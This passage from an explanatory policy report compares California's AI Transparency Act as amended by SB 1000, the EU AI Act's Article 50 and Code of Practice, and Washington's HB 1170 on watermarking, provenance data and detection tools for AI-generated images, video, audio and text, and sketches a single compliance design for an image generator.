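None of this has suspended California's Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. EPIC is right that an executive order can't do so by itself, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to pass a statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled, so the case left no precedent for California.

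Congress could settle the matter more directly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the executive actions. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

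A duty to mark pictures and offer a checking tool doesn't fit naturally into any of these. "Risk transparency" comes closest, but it more plausibly refers to developers' disclosures about the dangers of their models than to the origin of a particular picture. In November, Trahan also proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal bill. California's tool duty would therefore probably survive the bill in that form, though a broader bill could still override it.

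A company could also challenge the Act under the First Amendment by arguing that the state can't force it to attach a message to its users' pictures. The Assembly committee notes that legal proceedings have blocked two other California deepfake laws, but those laws restricted election content or required its removal. The AI Transparency Act lets people publish what they like and mainly requires facts about a file's origin, which should make it easier to defend. But US courts tend to be more tolerant of required factual disclosures when the product is commercial, and a hobbyist who gives away a model might argue that this tolerance shouldn't apply. Because the Legislature removed the threshold, the Act's opponents may now be able to challenge it through a hobbyist like this, who would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than Google.

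## Can one tool satisfy California, the European Union and Washington State?

One tool can satisfy all three if its provider designs it to meet both California's and the European Union's rules. The European Union's AI Act requires both marking and detection, and its duties began on the same day as California's. Washington State's law, which takes effect in February 2027, doesn't require a tool.

### What European law requires

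Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. It sets no minimum number of users. Providers must mark their output in a machine-readable format and make sure it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

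The European Commission (2026) states in its guidelines on the article that marking without a means of detection does not comply. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, says the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all language versions. By November 5, the Commission's web page described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages, one short of the EU's 24.

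Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice, which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. Signing it is voluntary, and the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says the Code adds no duties beyond the AI Act. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, judged the Code adequate on July 8 and 9. Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, although signing isn't conclusive proof. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes that companies that don't sign must justify their own measures to the authorities.

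On November 18, the European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the section for providers. They included six of the thirteen companies in Indicator's August test: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The other seven, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok, HeyGen, ElevenLabs, Suno and the developer of Grok, were not on the list.

An EU amendment gave systems on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). California gave older systems no extra time. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum European fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

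### Two marks and a free detector

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for most images, video and audio, on the grounds that no single technique yet meets all four of the AI Act's requirements. A provider may use one technique instead if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two together. Providers may also keep a record of past output, but that isn't enough alone.

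Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 150 English words, needs no mark. Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

The detector must be free and able to read every type of mark the provider uses. It must be available to the general public if the public may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators must always have free access with no limit on volume. OpenAI's offer of a higher API limit to newsrooms may therefore fall short, because it still caps their volume.

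The result must show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique, as far as technically feasible. The detector must also show any further information in the mark, but doesn't have to give a confidence score. Naming the technique helps experts, but most people will need an explanation.

Bontcheva and colleagues leave classifiers optional because they did not consider the technology mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. Under the Code, a signatory's detector therefore only has to read marks, whereas California's Act leaves that question open. The detector must still read those marks after what the Code lists as ordinary changes, including cropping, compression, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen.

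Signatories to the Code must test their systems before launch and regularly afterwards, using their own marked output and other content. They must show low error rates, but the Code doesn't define "low". Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company can largely choose its own tests, so two companies could report similar scores for watermarks of very different quality.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that checking for watermarks requires querying each company's detector in turn. The Code also requires signatories to adopt at least one solution to this problem by February 2, 2027. They could use a common method for sending queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that identifies the detector to use. California's Act has no comparable requirement.

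### Washington removed the tool from its bill

An earlier version of Washington's House Bill (HB) 1170 mirrored California's 2024 Act, including its visible labels, as CITED described, but the final law does not.

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* describes an earlier version of the bill with a "provenance detection tool", an optional visible label and a latent disclosure almost identical to California's. A Senate committee then removed the tool and latent disclosure requirements, along with the definition of "manifest", according to the Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*.

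The final text of Washington's law, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), takes effect on February 1, 2027. It requires provenance data in images, video and audio that a provider's system creates or materially alters. The data must "allow a user to assess whether" the system did so. California uses the same words for its tool, but Washington applies them to the data itself. A watermark that only its maker could read would probably fail this test, while Content Credentials should pass because anyone can check them with free software.

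Washington also requires providers to use reasonable methods to make the data difficult to remove, and it treats a commonly supported standard such as C2PA's as sufficient. This is lenient, since a screenshot completely removes C2PA's Content Credentials.

### The three sets of rules compared

| Subject | California after SB 1000 | European Union | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of any size whose system the public can use in the state | Providers of any size that offer a system in the EU | Providers whose system has over 1,000,000 monthly users and is available to consumers in the state |
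| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| What the tool must do | Let users assess whether the provider's system created or altered a file; show system provenance data; offer an API | Make AI content detectable; under the Code, read each type of mark and name the technique | No tool required |
| Visible labels | None required | Professional users must label deepfakes and some public-interest text; the Code encourages providers to offer a label option | None required |
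| Feasibility wording | Marks "to the extent it is technically feasible"; no qualifier for the tool | Marks and detection "as far as this is technically feasible", considering cost | Marks "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable" |
| Accuracy | No standard | "Reliable" and "robust"; the Code requires testing but sets no numerical minimum | No standard |
| Third-party tools | Allowed on conditions | Allowed, but the provider remains responsible | Not applicable |

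The feasibility wording matters most to small providers. The European Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective test that doesn't depend on one company's resources, although a method's cost can still count. Washington's word "commercially" gives a provider more room than California's wording does to argue that a method is too expensive.

### A design for one image generator

Suppose a company offers an image generator in Los Angeles, Berlin and Seattle and has three million monthly users. It has signed the European Code.

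A provider could attach Content Credentials to every picture and add a watermark that links to a stored copy of them. The credentials would contain all the details that California requires in a latent disclosure. The EU Code encourages most of these details but doesn't require them, so a design made only for Europe might leave them out.

The company would also run a free public web page that accepts uploads and web addresses, with an API for other software. The page would check for both marks, report which it found and show the system information. If it found neither, it would give no verdict on the picture's origin. It would delete each upload immediately after the check, as the Code requires.

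This design would satisfy Washington with no additions. To meet the Code in full, the company would also need:

- Documented tests of how well the marks survive everyday changes and deliberate attacks.
- A downloadable, digitally signed report of each result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check.
- One of the solutions for finding the right watermark detector, by February 2, 2027.

California adds its own requirements that the company collect feedback on the tool and not display personal information without the required consent. Under the Code, the company could meet the detection duty with downloadable software, but California requires a tool that works through an API or similar technology. A smaller company also couldn't use the Code's fee exception in California, where the tool must be free no matter how many files someone checks.

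A single policy for edited photographs has to satisfy all three laws, which exempt different edits. The European Commission's guidelines list blurring faces among the minor alterations that need no mark, so blurring a licence plate is probably exempt in the EU too, but California requires a mark for it. If an AI system turns a clear river brown, the EU requires a mark because it exempts only changes that leave the meaning intact, while California doesn't because it exempts any change of colour. Washington's list of minor modifications resembles California's but, like the EU's exemption, excludes changes that significantly affect meaning.

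None of the three laws forbids marking an exempt edit, so the company should leave an edit unmarked only if all three exempt it.

The hardest conflict concerns journalists and researchers. The Code entitles them to unlimited checks, so a company that limits everyone else has to find out who they are. The text of SB 1000 on CalMatters limits personal information to what is "strictly necessary", and verifying a reporter's identity to comply with a European code doesn't clearly fit that limit. The company could instead verify the newspaper and give it an API key that doesn't identify individual reporters, but freelance journalists would be harder to verify that way.

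If the company later adds a chatbot, it will need a watermark and detector for the chatbot's longer texts in Europe, but not in California or Washington.

A shared European detector could also help small Californian providers looking for a suitable third-party tool, but it would have to identify the provider. Article 50 only requires that people can detect content as AI-made, while California's tool must let a user assess whether a particular provider's system made it. The Code is closer to California's requirement because it describes checking whether content came from the signatory's own system.

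### Are the Californian and European rules "aligned"?

In August, the Office of Senator Josh Becker published a statement from Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, who led the working group on the Code's marking and detection rules. They called those rules "aligned" with California's Act and said the Act was instrumental in helping them define and negotiate the rules. Becker went further, saying, "This is now a global standard really because of my bill" (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*).

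The group's account of California's influence on the Code is credible because its members wrote the rules. Becker's claim is too broad. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, three months before Newsom signed SB 942, so California's law did not lead to Article 50. California also moved its start date from January to August 2026 to match Europe's. Becker also said Washington had adopted similar legislation, which is accurate about the marks but not about the tool.

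Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026), a law firm's alert from August 4, describes the two laws as developed independently but converging, and predicts that international companies will build one system for both. That description fits the laws as they stood in August. Both required machine-readable marks and a way for the public to check them, but they differed on which companies and edits they covered.

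Overall, SB 1000 brought California's duties for providers closer to the EU's. Like the EU, California now covers small providers, requires marks on altered as well as newly created content, and exempts minor edits. It also allows third-party tools and applies a feasibility limit to the whole marking duty. The new name, "disclosure verification tool", fits the Code's emphasis on reading marks better than "AI detection tool" did.

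SB 1000 made California's requirements for the tool differ more from the EU Code's on two points. The Code requires providers to delete uploaded files immediately, while SB 1000 removed California's separate limit on keeping them. The Code also requires a detector to show the additional information in a watermark, but California's tool may no longer have to if the watermark's format doesn't follow an established standard.

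The two systems now differ more sharply on visible labels. Neither requires a provider to offer them, but European law requires professional users to label deepfakes, and the Code encourages providers to help. A business in Berlin that posts a realistic AI-made picture of a flooded tunnel normally has to tell viewers that AI made it, while California's Act places no such duty on a business that posts the same picture in Los Angeles.
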